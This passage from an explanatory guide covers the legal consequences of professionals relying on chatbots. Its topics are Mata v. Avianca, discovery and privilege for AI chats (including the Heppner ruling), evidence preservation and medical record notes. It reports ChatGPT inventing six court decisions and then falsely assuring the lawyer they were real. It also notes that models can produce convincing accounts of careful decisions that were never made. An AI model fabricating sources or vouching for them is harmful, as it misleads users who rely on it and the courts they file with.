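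Directors can still use a chatbot as one of their sources, and courts generally presume that they made an informed decision in good faith. They can also rely on a finance director who used one, if the finance director did enough work to vouch for the report. If the finance director passed on a chatbot's valuation without reading it, relying on it would look much like relying on the 20-minute talk.

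Most managers aren't directors and don't have this protection. If a rejected candidate sues for discrimination, the employer usually has to give a legitimate reason for the decision. A chatbot's recommendation isn't such a reason, though the facts behind it might be.

### A lawyer who asked whether the cases were real

*Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, shows that a professional gains little by checking a chatbot's answer with the same chatbot. Roberto Mata, a passenger, had sued the airline, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched the law with ChatGPT, and the resulting brief cited six court decisions that didn't exist. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies.

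Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were all real and that he could find them in well-known legal databases. That assurance was almost worthless as evidence, but a search of those databases would have shown that the cases were fake.

In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers had a duty to make sure their filings were accurate. He penalised them largely because they had stood by the invented cases after the court and their opponents questioned them. The doctor with the chest-pain patient made a similar mistake when she asked the model to check its own answer, although nobody had told her that the time was wrong.

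### The transcript as evidence

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including chats with an AI system, through a process called discovery. Bradbury (2026), in *Your AI chats could be used in court*, reports that the Washington Post found 12 legal cases in which chat histories had already been used. Drawing on the Krafton case, the law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that if executives consult a chatbot without involving a lawyer, their prompts may become evidence.

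Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York considered whether either covers conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences after learning that he was under investigation. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

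In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality because the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose users' data to others. He had also used Claude on his own initiative. Sending the exchanges to his lawyers later didn't make them privileged, and they weren't work product because his lawyers hadn't asked for them. Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude would count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed its use.

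Other courts have been more protective. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* describes at least eight rulings in about four months, none of which an appeal court has reviewed. Several judges protected the chats of people representing themselves, reasoning that an AI tool isn't an adversary and that using one doesn't give up the protection. A court in Texas protected most of a company representative's ChatGPT conversations. Another court ordered an expert witness to hand over her prompts because the other side was entitled to examine her method. An expert who reran the chest-pain conversation with the correct time should expect to have to hand over those prompts too.

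These disagreements would hardly affect the doctor's original six messages. She wrote them to treat a patient, not to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, so neither rule would normally cover them. If she went home after hearing about the heart attack and asked a chatbot whether she had been negligent, the rulings would matter a great deal, and she would be safer asking a lawyer first. Using a personal account might keep a chat out of the patient's file, where the next doctor could have used it, but wouldn't necessarily keep it out of court.

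Deleting the chat could weaken someone's legal position. People who expect a lawsuit generally have a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and an American federal court can tell jurors to assume that deliberately destroyed messages were unfavourable to the person who destroyed them. The chat's contents may also survive elsewhere. Kim admitted deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, but his Slack message to Park preserved the first answer, and he had shared the later plan with a colleague.

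A transcript is also an incomplete record of a decision, because it shows what the doctor typed and read but not whether she looked at the patient again or opened his notes. A short entry in the medical record can add what is missing. In the chest-pain case, a good entry might have read: "Severe pain began 50 minutes before blood test, per nurse's notes. Troponin too early to rule out heart attack. Plan before consulting AI: keep in, repeat test. AI agrees." A reviewer could then see where the crucial fact came from and what the doctor thought before the model could influence her. A manager could keep a similar note of her first ranking and of any new fact that changed it.

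Such a note is useful only to the extent that the doctor did the checking it describes. A language model can write a convincing account of a careful decision in seconds, so a hospital that judges its doctors by their notes will probably get many such accounts, whether or not the decisions were careful. But electronic medical records usually log who opened which page and when. In the chest-pain case, the log would show that the doctor never opened the nurse's notes.
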